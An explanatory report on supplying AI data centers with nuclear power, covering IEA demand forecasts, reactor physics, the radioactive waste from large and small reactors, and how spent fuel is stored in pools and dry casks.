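# Nuclear power for AI data centers: radioactive waste, cooling water and the limits on building reactors

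## Why do AI companies want nuclear power, and how does a reactor supply it?

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. They supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and more than 50 countries now have plans or targets for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Technology companies have become prominent backers, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have all announced nuclear agreements to help power their data centers, the buildings full of computers where they train and run AI models. More reactors would produce more radioactive waste and need more cooling water, and reactors take years to license and build.

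### Units, and a reference plant

Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses energy, measured in watts. An electric kettle draws about 2 kilowatts (thousand watts). Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports that a conventional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (million watts) and an AI-focused one draws 100 megawatts or more. A 100-megawatt site can use as much electricity as 100,000 households. A large reactor produces about 1 gigawatt (billion watts), enough for ten such sites.

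Energy is power multiplied by time. A plant that delivers 1 gigawatt for one hour supplies 1 gigawatt-hour. A thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's annual consumption.

A reference plant makes these quantities easier to compare. Take a reactor with 1 gigawatt of electrical output and a capacity factor of 92%, meaning that over a year it delivers 92% of the most it could possibly produce. American reactors do about this well; the missing 8% goes mostly to refueling and repairs. A year has 8,760 hours, so the plant's annual output is

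1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.92 ≈ 8,060 gigawatt-hours, or about 8 TWh.

### How much electricity data centers use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, publishes the most widely used forecasts of data-center electricity use. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand by then. That equals the annual output of about 60 reference plants in 2025 and nearly 120 in 2030. All the world's reactors generated 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026), so data centers in 2030 would use a little over a third of that.

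The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than a simple text answer. Despite the efficiency gains, data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. The IEA thinks a much faster rise before 2030 is unlikely because chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are in short supply. It thinks consumption could exceed its forecast after 2030, and hardly any new reactors meant for data centers will be running before then.

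In the central scenario of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), the growth of data centers leads to more than 320 gigawatts of new capacity between 2024 and 2035, of which nearly 20 gigawatts is nuclear. All of the new nuclear capacity arrives between 2030 and 2035, and most of it comes from small reactors in the United States and China. Renewables make up nearly two-thirds of the total, and batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, make up about 45 gigawatts.

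Twenty out of 320 is about 6%, but this capacity figure understates nuclear's share of the energy. Capacity is maximum output, and over a year a solar farm delivers perhaps a quarter of its maximum, while a reactor delivers nine-tenths. According to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, nuclear and natural gas each add about 175 TWh of supply for data centers by 2035, while renewables add more than 450 TWh. Nuclear therefore accounts for around a fifth of the total increase. Twenty reference plants would generate 160 TWh, so the new reactors could provide most of the added nuclear supply. The rest presumably comes from other reactors on the same grids, since the IEA counts the electricity that physically reaches data centers, regardless of who holds the contract.

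The 2025 split is still in use, but other figures have changed. Conditional agreements between data-center operators and small-reactor projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In November 2026 the agency also raised its outlook for nuclear power generally, with much of the increase in China and the United States. It now projects that world capacity will grow from 420 gigawatts in 2024 to 592 in 2035 under governments' stated policies, World Nuclear News reported. The 20 gigawatts for data centers is about 12% of that 172-gigawatt increase, so most of the new capacity would serve other customers.

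The technology companies' agreements may not lead to working reactors. Green (2026) argues in *Will data centres go nuclear?* that the commitments are largely non-binding and that many depend on designs nobody has yet commercialized. Green is a longtime opponent of nuclear power, but the article's count does show how few small reactors there are. Even on a loose definition, two operate worldwide and five are under construction, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The IEA modeled three cases besides its central "Base" case, and in "Headwinds", the one with the weakest conditions for AI, the investments in small reactors never materialize.

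| IEA case | Generation for data centers in 2035 | Nuclear share | Equivalent in reference plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 790 TWh | about 10% | about 10 |
| High Efficiency | about 1,100 TWh | 16–18% | 22–25 |
| Base | 1,300 TWh | 16–18% | 26–29 |
| Lift-Off | nearly 2,000 TWh | 16–18% | 40–45 |

The figures in the last column come from dividing by the reference plant's output, and they include reactors that already run. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* attributes 15% of the 460 TWh generated for data centers in 2024 to nuclear, which is the output of eight or nine reference plants. Nuclear supply to data centers therefore barely grows in the Headwinds case.

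### Why steady, low-carbon power appeals

The servers are the expensive part of an AI data center. According to the IEA, they can cost $30,000 for each kilowatt of power they draw, about ten times the figure for an aluminum smelter. At that price, a 100-megawatt site holds $3 billion of equipment, and every idle hour wastes some of it. Operators therefore run AI servers at around 90% of capacity, day and night. Reactor owners also want to run their plants at full power, because most of a reactor's cost is in construction and little is in fuel.

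A reactor supplies power around the clock with very low emissions, and few other sources do both. Wind and solar farms emit no carbon dioxide in operation, but their output depends on the weather. Gas plants run on demand but emit carbon dioxide, and a 70% jump in orders for their turbines in 2025 has strained manufacturers. Several of the largest technology companies have public climate targets, and the IEA expects emissions from powering data centers to double, to around 350 million tons a year in 2035.

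The argument is good, but companies and their suppliers sometimes overstate it. A data center needs a steady supply of power, but that supply doesn't have to come from a steady power plant. A grid can combine many variable sources, and the IEA estimates that batteries that cycle about 300 times a year can shift a megawatt-hour from one time to another for less than $100. In the same analysis, the IEA found that the existing American power system could absorb up to 70 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their draw from the grid during 1% of hours. An AI data center's load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, far faster than any reactor can follow, so these sites need batteries whatever their source of power.

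A developer can have a data center operating in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but no one builds a large reactor that fast. Until 2030, the IEA expects renewables to meet nearly half of the added demand from data centers, and gas and coal to meet more than 40%.

### How a reactor turns fission into electricity

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose nucleus splits readily when a slow neutron strikes it. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which rarely splits this way. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, in a process called fission, it breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases two or three neutrons. The lighter nuclei fly apart at high speed and heat the fuel by colliding with the atoms around them. The chain reaction holds steady if, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Operators regulate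 the reaction with materials that absorb neutrons, such as control rods, which they slide in or out of the reactor core.

Most of the fragments are radioactive. They keep decaying and giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and they are the main reason used fuel needs both cooling and shielding.

In the most common type of reactor, the light-water reactor, the fuel is ceramic uranium pellets stacked in long metal tubes, with ordinary water flowing between the tubes. The water carries away heat and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps this water liquid at over 300°C, and its heat passes through metal tubes to a second loop of water, which boils. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel. After that, a nuclear plant works much like a coal plant. The steam turns a turbine, which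 drives a generator, and then enters a condenser, where cold water running through thousands of tubes turns it back into liquid. Pumps return the liquid to be heated again.

It may seem perverse to make steam at such expense and then cool it. But steam pushes a turbine only if the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure in front. Condensing the steam creates a near-vacuum at the turbine's outlet, and to condense steam one has to take heat out of it. Behind this lies a law of physics: no engine can turn all of its heat into work. The largest fraction that it can convert is

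1 − T_cold / T_hot,

where T_hot is the temperature at which heat enters the engine, T_cold is the temperature at which it leaves, and both count from absolute zero. Steam in a light-water plant reaches about 285°C (558 kelvin), and a condenser might sit at 35°C (308 kelvin). The ceiling is then 1 − 308/558, or about 45%. Friction and other losses bring a real plant down to about 33%.

The reference plant produces about 3 gigawatts of heat to generate 1 gigawatt of electricity, and the other 2 gigawatts have to go into a river, a lake, the sea or the air. Hotter steam would increase the share of heat converted to electricity. Modern coal plants, with steam at 550°C or more, convert around 40%. A light-water reactor cannot easily reach those temperatures, because hotter water needs even higher pressure to stay liquid and the metal around the fuel can only withstand so much heat.

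### Fuel and reactor types

Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons it slows. With natural uranium, too few would remain to keep the chain reaction going, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which contains about 3–5% uranium-235. Enrichment plants usually raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning a uranium gas in fast centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones.

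"Small modular reactor" and "advanced reactor" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts and is designed to be built largely in factories. It would take more than three SMRs to match the reference plant. Some, such as the BWRX-300 from GE Vernova and Hitachi, are small light-water reactors that use conventional fuel. "Advanced" usually refers to designs that use a coolant other than ordinary water. Kairos Power, Google's partner, uses molten salt; X-energy, which Amazon has backed, uses helium gas; and TerraPower uses liquid sodium in a 345-megawatt reactor, which is slightly too large to count as an SMR.

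These coolants allow higher temperatures, and therefore more electricity from the same heat. Salt and sodium also work at close to atmospheric pressure, so reactors that use them do not need a massive pressure vessel. However, the industry has far less operating experience with these coolants, and many of the designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 5% and 20%.

### Four routes to nuclear supply

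A technology company can get nuclear electricity in four ways:

- It can sign a contract for the output of a plant that is already running.
- It can pay for an uprate, a set of changes that lets a running plant produce more.
- It can support the restart of a closed reactor.
- It can help to bring about a new one.

News coverage often confuses restarted reactors with new ones. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), for instance, reports that Microsoft is buying power from "new reactors" at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the deal is to restart a unit that closed in 2019.

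A contract with a running plant adds no power, waste or water use by itself, because the reactor would have run anyway. It changes who pays for the electricity, and the plant's former customers may have to find another supply, possibly from gas. The exception is a contract that saves a plant from closing, because the waste and water use then continue along with the power. Uprates, restarts and new reactors add output, but they also produce more spent fuel and waste heat.

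### Harm and constraint

Radioactive waste, warm rivers, slow licensing and scarce fuel each raise two separate questions about nuclear power, though arguments often treat these problems as one kind of objection. The first is what harm the problem does to people or the environment, and how much per unit of electricity. The second is whether it limits how much nuclear power data centers can get, or when they can get it.

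Whether a problem causes harm is a separate question from whether it limits a plant's output. For example, warm water from a plant might hurt fish without reducing the electricity it generates, while a shortage of enriched uranium could keep a finished reactor from running without injuring anyone.

A binding constraint is a limit that stops, delays or caps nuclear supply for data centers, rather than only adding cost or harm. A limit is binding if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would give data centers more nuclear power or provide it sooner. This test can miss limits that hold at the same time. If a reactor lacks both a license and fuel, solving only one problem would not increase supply, so the test would wrongly count neither as binding. Such limits have to be tested together. Law can also turn a harm into a constraint, as when a limit on river temperature, written to protect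 fish, forces a plant to cut its output on a hot day.

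## How much radioactive waste would the added reactors make?

The IEA expects data centers to bring about 20 gigawatts of new reactors by 2035. Those reactors would discharge roughly 400 metric tons of spent fuel a year, about a fifth of what American reactors discharge now. Spent fuel, which operators remove because it no longer sustains the chain reaction efficiently, makes up little of the volume of nuclear waste but holds most of the radioactivity. Reactors also leave contaminated equipment and concrete behind, and mining and enriching uranium for their fuel produces a much greater weight of waste.

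### Classes of waste

Regulators sort radioactive waste mainly by how much shielding and cooling it needs, and for how long. Low-level waste includes used gloves, filters, tools and lightly contaminated rubble, and most of it can go into trenches or vaults near the surface. Intermediate-level waste, such as the resins that clean a reactor's water, needs shielding but little or no cooling. High-level waste needs both shielding and cooling. It consists of spent fuel that a country does not plan to reuse, plus the concentrated residue from reprocessing, which separates uranium and plutonium from spent fuel.

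US rules divide low-level waste into Classes A, B and C, which can be buried at shallow depth, and "greater than Class C", which will probably have to be buried much deeper. The rules have no separate class for intermediate-level waste.

The International Atomic Energy Agency counted about 32 million cubic meters of solid radioactive waste worldwide at the end of 2019, according to Nuclear Engineering International. More than 92% of the volume was low-level or very low-level waste, but intermediate- and high-level waste contained about 95% of the radioactivity. In Britain, high-level waste alone makes up less than 3% of the volume but contains almost 97% of the radioactivity, according to the World Nuclear Waste Report (2019).

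Much of a nuclear plant's low-level waste, by volume, comes from dismantling the plant after it closes. *Nuclear waste attributes of near-term deployable small modular reactors* (Kim, Boing and Dixon, 2024), a study from two US national laboratories, estimated that dismantling a large pressurized-water reactor would produce about 41,000 cubic meters, nearly all of it concrete. Over the reference plant's 60-year life, that is about 600 cubic meters per year of operation. Actual totals at US plants have ranged from 8,200 to 109,000 cubic meters, mainly because some crews cleaned the buildings before demolishing them and others did not.

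### Spent fuel from the reference plant

The amount of spent fuel depends on how much heat a reactor produces and how much it gets from each ton of fuel. The heat per ton is called burnup, and large light-water reactors reach about 50 gigawatt-days per ton. The reference plant produces 3,030 megawatts of heat and runs 92% of the time, so its annual discharge is

3,030 MW × 365 days × 0.92 ÷ 50,000 MW-days per ton ≈ 20 tons.

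This weight includes only the uranium that went into the fuel, not the metal tubes and fittings. With those included, the fuel takes up about 9 cubic meters, less than a third of a small shipping container, though it could not safely be packed that tightly. Operators would remove it as about 48 assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods handled as single units. A 100-megawatt AI data center running at 90% of capacity entirely on nuclear power would account for about 2 tons a year, or five assemblies.

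Twenty reference plants would discharge about 400 tons of spent fuel a year. American reactors discharge about 2,000 tons a year, according to Stanford University's *Small modular reactors produce high levels of nuclear waste*, and the world's reactors discharge about 7,000. Over 60 years, the twenty plants would produce 24,000 tons, as much as American reactors now produce in 12 years. Some of this spent fuel would be in China.

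The formula also shows that the amount of fuel a reactor needs depends on burnup, the heat it gets from each ton. A reactor that got only 25 gigawatt-days from each ton would need twice as much fuel as one that got 50 to produce the same heat. Much of the argument over small reactors is about burnup.

### Waste from mining and enrichment

Enrichment plants leave behind depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Suppose that a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% uranium-235, makes fuel at 4.5% and leaves the remainder at 0.25%. Since enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, each ton of fuel requires

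(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 9.2 tons of natural uranium,

and 8.2 tons of that becomes depleted uranium. The reference plant therefore needs about 185 tons of natural uranium a year and leaves about 165 tons of depleted uranium, eight times the weight of its spent fuel. Twenty plants would leave 3,300 tons a year.

Depleted uranium is only weakly radioactive at first, but it grows more radioactive over hundreds of thousands of years as its decay products build up. The more immediate danger is chemical, because the uranium leaves the enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moist air to form toxic hydrogen fluoride. According to Kim and colleagues, it can go into specified near-surface sites once a conversion plant has turned it into a stable oxide.

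Mining produces the most waste by weight. If the ore contains 0.1% uranium, producing 185 tons of uranium takes 185,000 tons of ore. A mill crushes the ore, dissolves out the uranium and leaves nearly all of the rest as a sandy sludge called tailings. Richer ores leave far less. The tailings keep about 85% of the ore's radioactivity, because the mill removes the uranium but leaves its decay products, including radium, which gives off radon gas. More than half of the world's uranium is now dissolved underground and pumped up through wells. This method leaves hardly any tailings, but it can contaminate groundwater.

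These wastes get less attention than spent fuel but may do more damage in practice, because a poorly covered tailings pile can release dust, radon and contaminated water for centuries. American reactors run mostly on imported uranium, so most of this harm would occur far from the data centers.

### How heat and radioactivity fall

Fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive. After several years in a reactor, fuel with a burnup of 50 contains about 4% fission products, the fragments of split atoms, and about 1% plutonium (Krall, Macfarlane and Ewing, 2022, *Nuclear waste from small modular reactors*). Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Nearly all the rest is still uranium. The reference plant therefore discharges about 800 kilograms of fission products and 200 kilograms of plutonium each year. An unshielded assembly would still give someone standing beside it a fatal dose within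 minutes ten years after it was removed from the reactor.

Each radioactive isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. A sample of N atoms decays at a rate of

0.693 × N ÷ half-life.

The shorter an isotope's half-life, the more intense the radiation from a given number of its atoms and the sooner that radiation fades. Spent fuel contains isotopes with half-lives from seconds to millions of years, so its radioactivity falls very quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

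Just after operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat equal to about 6–7% of the reactor's full thermal power, or about 200 megawatts in the reference plant. This decay heat drops to around 1% after an hour and 0.5%, or 15 megawatts, after a day. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011 because they lost cooling during this period. After ten years, a ton of spent fuel gives off about 1.9 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle draws, and after a century about 450 watts.

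The table gives the radioactivity of one year's discharge from the reference plant, scaled from Kim and colleagues' figures. A curie is 37 billion decays per second.

| Years after removal | Radioactivity (curies) | Share of the 10-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 million | 100% |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 11% |
| 1,000 | 47,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 13,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 0.01% |

Between 10 and 100 years after the fuel leaves the reactor, most of its heat comes from cesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 years. Only about a thousandth of each is left after 300 years. Americium-241 and plutonium-238 then produce most of the heat until about year 1,000. From then until about year 100,000, most of the toxicity comes from two longer-lived forms of plutonium, one with a half-life of 24,000 years.

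### Why volume is a poor measure

Countries plan to bury spent fuel in deep geological repositories, which are tunnels hundreds of meters down in stable rock. Heat can damage the clay and metal around the fuel, so most designs keep them below 100°C. Engineers have to space hotter canisters farther apart, so the size of a repository depends more on the fuel's heat than on its volume. Fuel that cools at the surface for longer before burial needs less space.

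In *Cross-disciplinary Reactor-to-Repository Framework for Evaluating Spent Nuclear Fuel from Advanced Reactors*, Wainwright, Christiaen and colleagues (2024) simulated the fuel from several reactor types, calculated how far apart packages of the spent fuel would have to be in a clay repository, and modeled what groundwater would carry away. Per unit of electricity, a helium-cooled reactor produced 25 to 30 times the volume of spent fuel of a large light-water reactor, but the fuel needed about 30% less repository area because its heat was spread through a larger volume. A small light-water reactor with a burnup of only 15 gigawatt-days per metric ton produced 3.3 times the weight of spent fuel of the large reactor and also needed less area.

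The area needed for disposal has a limited effect on cost, because excavating and refilling the tunnels accounts for only about 10% of the cost of decommissioning and disposal, according to Krall and colleagues. But bulky fuel still means more packages to fill, ship and lower into the ground.

In most repository models, the largest doses after burial come from a few long-lived isotopes that travel easily in groundwater, such as iodine-129, whose half-life is about 16 million years. Volume is therefore also a poor guide to the danger after burial, and so is total toxicity. Developers sometimes compare reactors by "radiotoxicity", the dose people would receive if they swallowed the waste. Plutonium contributes most of that dose for most of the first 100,000 years, but buried plutonium hardly moves. Much of it stays trapped in the uranium oxide, which barely dissolves in water without oxygen,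 at less than a quarter of a microgram of uranium per liter.

All reactors make iodine-129, because fission produces it. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, make more of it per unit of energy, because plutonium yields about 2.6 times as much iodine-129 per fission as uranium-235 does. The form of the fuel affects how soon the iodine escapes. In simulations by Wainwright and colleagues, metallic fuel dissolved within 4,000 years after its waste package failed, while uranium oxide took at least 800,000 years. TRISO fuel, which is made of tiny coated grains, barely degraded in 10 million years.

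Even in the model's worst case, people drinking well water 10 kilometers away would receive about a billionth of a millisievert a year from iodine. The American limit for the proposed Yucca Mountain repository is 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years. The model covered a single isotope at a generic clay site, so its ranking of fuels is more useful than its absolute doses. One of its authors also worked for a company developing a reactor that uses TRISO fuel.

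### The dispute over small reactors

Most of the new reactors for data centers would be small modular reactors (SMRs), and researchers disagree about whether these make more waste. The dispute began when a 2022 paper by Krall and colleagues concluded that SMRs would increase the volume of waste by a factor of 2 to 30. Krall worked for the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, and her coauthor Macfarlane had chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the criticism was hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders.

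The researchers compared a large pressurized-water reactor with three small designs: NuScale's water-cooled reactor, Toshiba's sodium-cooled 4S and Terrestrial Energy's molten-salt reactor. Their argument starts with neutron leakage. A small core has more surface area relative to its volume, so a larger share of its neutrons escape before splitting an atom. POWER's *Researchers Say SMRs Will Produce More Waste Than Large Nuclear Reactors* reports estimates that the large reactor would lose less than 3% of its neutrons and NuScale's more than 7%. Fast reactors such as the 4S would lose between 4% and 25%.

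A core that loses more neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction for as long on the same fuel, so it gets less energy from each ton (a lower burnup) and discharges more spent fuel. Escaping neutrons also make the surrounding steel radioactive. Designers can put reflectors around the core to send neutrons back, but the reflectors eventually become waste too. In the sodium and molten-salt designs, the coolant itself becomes radioactive, and workers have to treat it chemically before burying it.

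The factor of 30 is the largest increase for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste. Spent fuel rose by at most 5.5 times, and short-lived waste of the same levels by up to 35 times. The paper also treats the volume of waste as less important than its heat and chemistry.

A less discussed problem is that spent fuel with low burnup still contains a lot of uranium-235 and plutonium, and if too much of it sits together in water, the chain reaction can restart. According to the paper's calculations, this would take more than 1,000 kilograms of spent fuel from a large reactor, about 200 kilograms from a NuScale reactor and less than 10 kilograms from a sodium-cooled one. A canister that holds four ordinary fuel assemblies might hold only one of NuScale's.

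NuScale replied that the paper analyzed the wrong reactor. The authors had used a core producing 160 megawatts of heat, while the company now planned to sell a 250-megawatt version with an average burnup of about 45, close to that of existing plants. The authors answered that they chose the smaller core because the NRC had reviewed it. They had requested its burnup under the Freedom of Information Act, but the number was blacked out, so they calculated it. They expected the 250-megawatt core to make less waste than the 160-megawatt one but still more than a large reactor. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that Terrestrial Energy objected to the paper's statements about flammable fuels and highly radioactive coolant.

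Wainwright and colleagues reviewed the conflicting studies and traced much of the disagreement to the inputs. The 2022 paper compared NuScale's reactor at a burnup of 34 with a large reactor at 60, a higher burnup than most comparisons assume. The difference in burnup accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The paper also counted the empty space inside the core as part of the fuel's volume, which raised the ratio to about 2.5. The national laboratories assumed burnups of 49.5 and 50, counted only the fuel assemblies and found a difference of about 10%.

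The laboratories' estimate of spent fuel from the current NuScale design is therefore more convincing, and it is consistent with the 2022 paper's prediction for the larger core. The higher burnup would also ease the canister problem, since, according to that paper, four assemblies of ordinary fuel with a burnup above 39 can safely go in one canister. Sodium-cooled reactors would still have the problem.

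The laboratories' results support the 2022 paper on activated parts. Kim and colleagues found that dismantling a NuScale reactor would produce nearly six times as much greater-than-Class-C waste per unit of electricity as dismantling a large reactor. For X-energy's Xe-100, the multiple could reach 193 if its graphite blocks stayed in place for the reactor's whole life. Replacing the blocks in time would avoid this but create more Class B and C waste. A large reactor produces very little greater-than-Class-C waste from dismantling, about an eighth of a cubic meter per gigawatt-year. Kim and colleagues saw "no major challenges" in managing SMR waste compared with that of a large reactor. The US Department of Energy, which also supports these designs, funded their work.

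The table applies the laboratories' figures to 20 gigawatts of capacity, as if every reactor had the same design. Natrium is TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor.

| Design | Spent fuel per year | Volume of that fuel | Depleted uranium per year | Heat from that fuel after 100 years | Greater-than-Class-C parts, per year of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | 400 tons | 180 m³ | 3,300 tons | 180 kW | 2 m³ |
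| NuScale | 440 tons | 190 m³ | 4,000 tons | 190 kW | 13 m³ |
| Natrium | 110 tons | 100 m³ | 3,800 tons | 86 kW | 0–10 m³ |
| Xe-100 | 100 tons | 2,200 m³ | 3,200 tons | 120 kW | 0–450 m³ |

The Xe-100 would produce the least spent fuel by weight but by far the most by volume, because each of its graphite pebbles, about the size of a billiard ball, contains only 7 grams of uranium. Natrium does well on weight, volume and heat, but its spent fuel would be 47% more radiotoxic than a large reactor's after 10,000 years. All these figures are calculated for designs that have not yet run commercially, and companies keep some of the details secret.

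Macfarlane and Philseo Kim later published another study on the subject in *Progress in Nuclear Energy*. CleanTechnica's *Small Modular Reactors and the Big Questions of Cost & Waste* (2025) reports that they found 2 to 30 times more spent fuel per unit of energy. The 2022 paper gave the same range for all waste, so the article, by a longtime critic of SMRs, may have confused the two.

The variety of the new waste may cause more trouble than its volume. British academics and officials have counted more than 80 small and advanced designs with no clear plan for their waste, and they warn of "staggeringly high and unconstrained costs", according to the American Nuclear Society article *Bulletin article argues for more certainty in advanced reactor waste management*. Some of these wastes are manageable, and American facilities have already turned the sodium from two old reactors into a stable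 solid. Molten salt has been harder to manage. After an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee shut down, uranium compounds migrated out of its salt and nearly restarted the chain reaction, and nobody has developed a way to cut up and package the salt that remains. Small light-water reactors such as the BWRX-300 avoid most of these problems because their spent fuel is much like the fuel the industry already handles.

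## Where is spent fuel kept now, and does the lack of a repository stop new reactors?

Almost all American spent fuel is still at the plants that produced it. Operators cool it in a pool of water for several years and then seal it in dry casks, which are steel canisters inside thick steel or concrete shells. The country has no deep geological repository to send it to, which has cost taxpayers billions of dollars but held up few reactors. Several states forbid new reactors until there is a means of permanent disposal, but federal law does not, and the two big data-center states, Virginia and Texas, have never had such a ban.

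### From the reactor to the pool

Every 18 to 24 months, a plant's crew shuts the reactor down and replaces about a third of its fuel. They flood the space above the core so that each spent assembly stays underwater as they lift it out and move it through a passage to a nearby pool.

The pool has a steel lining and reinforced-concrete walls several feet thick. It is about 40 feet deep, with more than 20 feet of water above the fuel, according to NRC's *Spent Fuel Storage in Pools and Dry Casks*. The water blocks nearly all the radiation, so workers can safely stand at the edge. A cooling system removes the decay heat from the water. Metal plates between the assemblies absorb neutrons so that the chain reaction cannot restart. If the cooling fails, the water warms slowly enough to give operators time to repair the system or add water.

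Designers expected fuel to spend only a few years in the pool before going to a reprocessing plant. Commercial reprocessing failed in the United States, and by the early 1980s the pools were filling up. Operators made room for a while by packing the assemblies closer together, and in 1986 they began moving the oldest fuel into casks.

### From the pool to a dry cask

Fuel has to cool in water first because a cask loses heat only to the air around it. *Spent Nuclear Fuel and Reprocessing Waste Inventory* (Banerjee and Gadey, 2025) gives the decay heat of pressurized-water reactor fuel at burnups of 40 and 60 gigawatt-days per ton. The table multiplies the midpoint of the two heat values by 12.8 tons, the average load of an American cask.

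| Years after removal | Heat per ton | Heat from one cask load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 kW | 156 kW |
| 10 | 2.0 kW | 26 kW |
| 30 | 1.2 kW | 15 kW |
| 50 | 0.85 kW | 11 kW |
| 100 | 0.45 kW | 6 kW |

Casks can handle up to about 45 kilowatts of heat, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026), so a full load of year-old fuel would overheat one. Operators typically wait at least five years, and often about ten, before moving fuel into casks. By then, a loaded cask usually gives off less heat than a home-heating system, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Dry Cask Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

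To load a cask, workers lower an empty canister into the pool and place the spent fuel in it underwater. They fit a lid, lift the canister out inside a heavy shield, drain and dry it, and fill it with helium, which conducts heat well and does not corrode metal. After welding the canister shut, they put it in a concrete shell with vents at the top and bottom. Cool air enters at the bottom, warms against the steel canister, rises and leaves at the top. The fuel's heat drives this flow, so the cask needs no fans, pumps or electricity.

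The reference plant discharges about 20 tons of fuel a year, so it fills

20 tons ÷ 12.8 tons per cask ≈ 1.6 casks a year.

Counting fuel assemblies gives nearly the same result. The plant discharges 48 a year, and a typical cask holds about 32 from a pressurized-water reactor, according to the National Academies' *Background on Dry Cask Storage*. Over 60 years the plant would fill about 94 casks. A 100-megawatt AI data center running entirely on nuclear power would account for one cask every six years.

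The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that Microsoft's contract is meant to restart ran from 1974 to 2019. All its spent fuel, 786 tons, is stored at the site in 46 casks, about one for each year of operation.

### How much fuel there is

Banerjee and Gadey found that American plants and one separate storage pool in Illinois held 95,117 tons of commercial spent fuel at 73 sites at the end of 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA releases interactive tool on global spent nuclear fuel* puts the world's stored total at about 322,000 tons, so the United States holds nearly 30% of it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) estimates that American reactors could produce another 85,000 tons by 2070.

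All the recent growth in spent fuel storage has been in dry casks, which held about 14,000 tons in 2009 and 53,000 tons in 2024. The amount in pools fell only from 49,000 tons to 42,000 tons over the same period, because operators mostly moved just enough fuel to casks to make room for more.

Space for spent fuel is not a serious problem in the United States. McCullum (2025), of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, says that all the country's pools and casks would fit in one large retail distribution warehouse. Twenty reference plants would fill about 31 casks a year, or about 1,900 over 60 years, while the existing reactors are on course to fill more than 10,000.

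A plant that can't get permission to expand its storage can be forced to shut down, because a reactor with a full pool and no casks cannot refuel. Japanese plants hold about 19,000 tons of spent fuel, nearly 80% of their capacity, and some pools are closer to full, according to Deep Isolation (2026), a company that sells waste-disposal technology. Minnesota's Prairie Island plant had a similar problem in the 1990s, when the state legislature allowed it only 17 casks. The legislature later allowed more.

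### The safety record and the open risks

The NRC says dry storage has released no radiation that affected the public or contaminated the environment since it began in 1986. A study the agency published in 2007, covering one cask design at one plant, estimated that a person living nearby had about a 2 in a trillion risk of fatal cancer from the cask in its first year, and a lower risk after that. The NRC licenses these casks, so it has a stake in finding them safe. Still, a record of nearly 40 years and more than 4,000 casks is strong evidence that they are safe for decades, though much weaker evidence that they are safe for centuries.

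Pools are a bigger concern. If an earthquake or an attack drained one, recently discharged fuel could become hot enough for its zirconium-alloy tubes to burn in air. The fire could spread to older assemblies, and the smoke would carry cesium-137 over a wide area. The NRC estimated in a 2014 study that a severe earthquake would cause a radioactive release from the pool of a plant like Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania at most about once in 10 million years. Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel objected in *Science* in 2017 that the NRC had left out terrorism and underestimated the damage. They wrote that a major pool fire could, on average, force about 8 million people to move and cost $2 trillion.

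Multiplying the NRC's probability by its critics' estimate of the damage gives an expected loss of $200,000 a year for each pool, which would not justify much spending. If a release were a hundred times more likely, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. The dispute therefore depends mostly on the probability, and nobody can calculate the chance of a successful attack with much confidence.

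Moving older fuel out of the pools sooner would leave less to burn in a fire. The NRC considered requiring this after the Fukushima accident and decided against it, though it ordered better instruments and backup ways to cool the pools. A new plant could avoid crowding its pool from the start. If the reference plant moved its fuel after five years, the pool would hold about 240 spent assemblies, compared with 480 if it waited ten. The hottest fuel would still be in the pool, so some risk of fire would remain.

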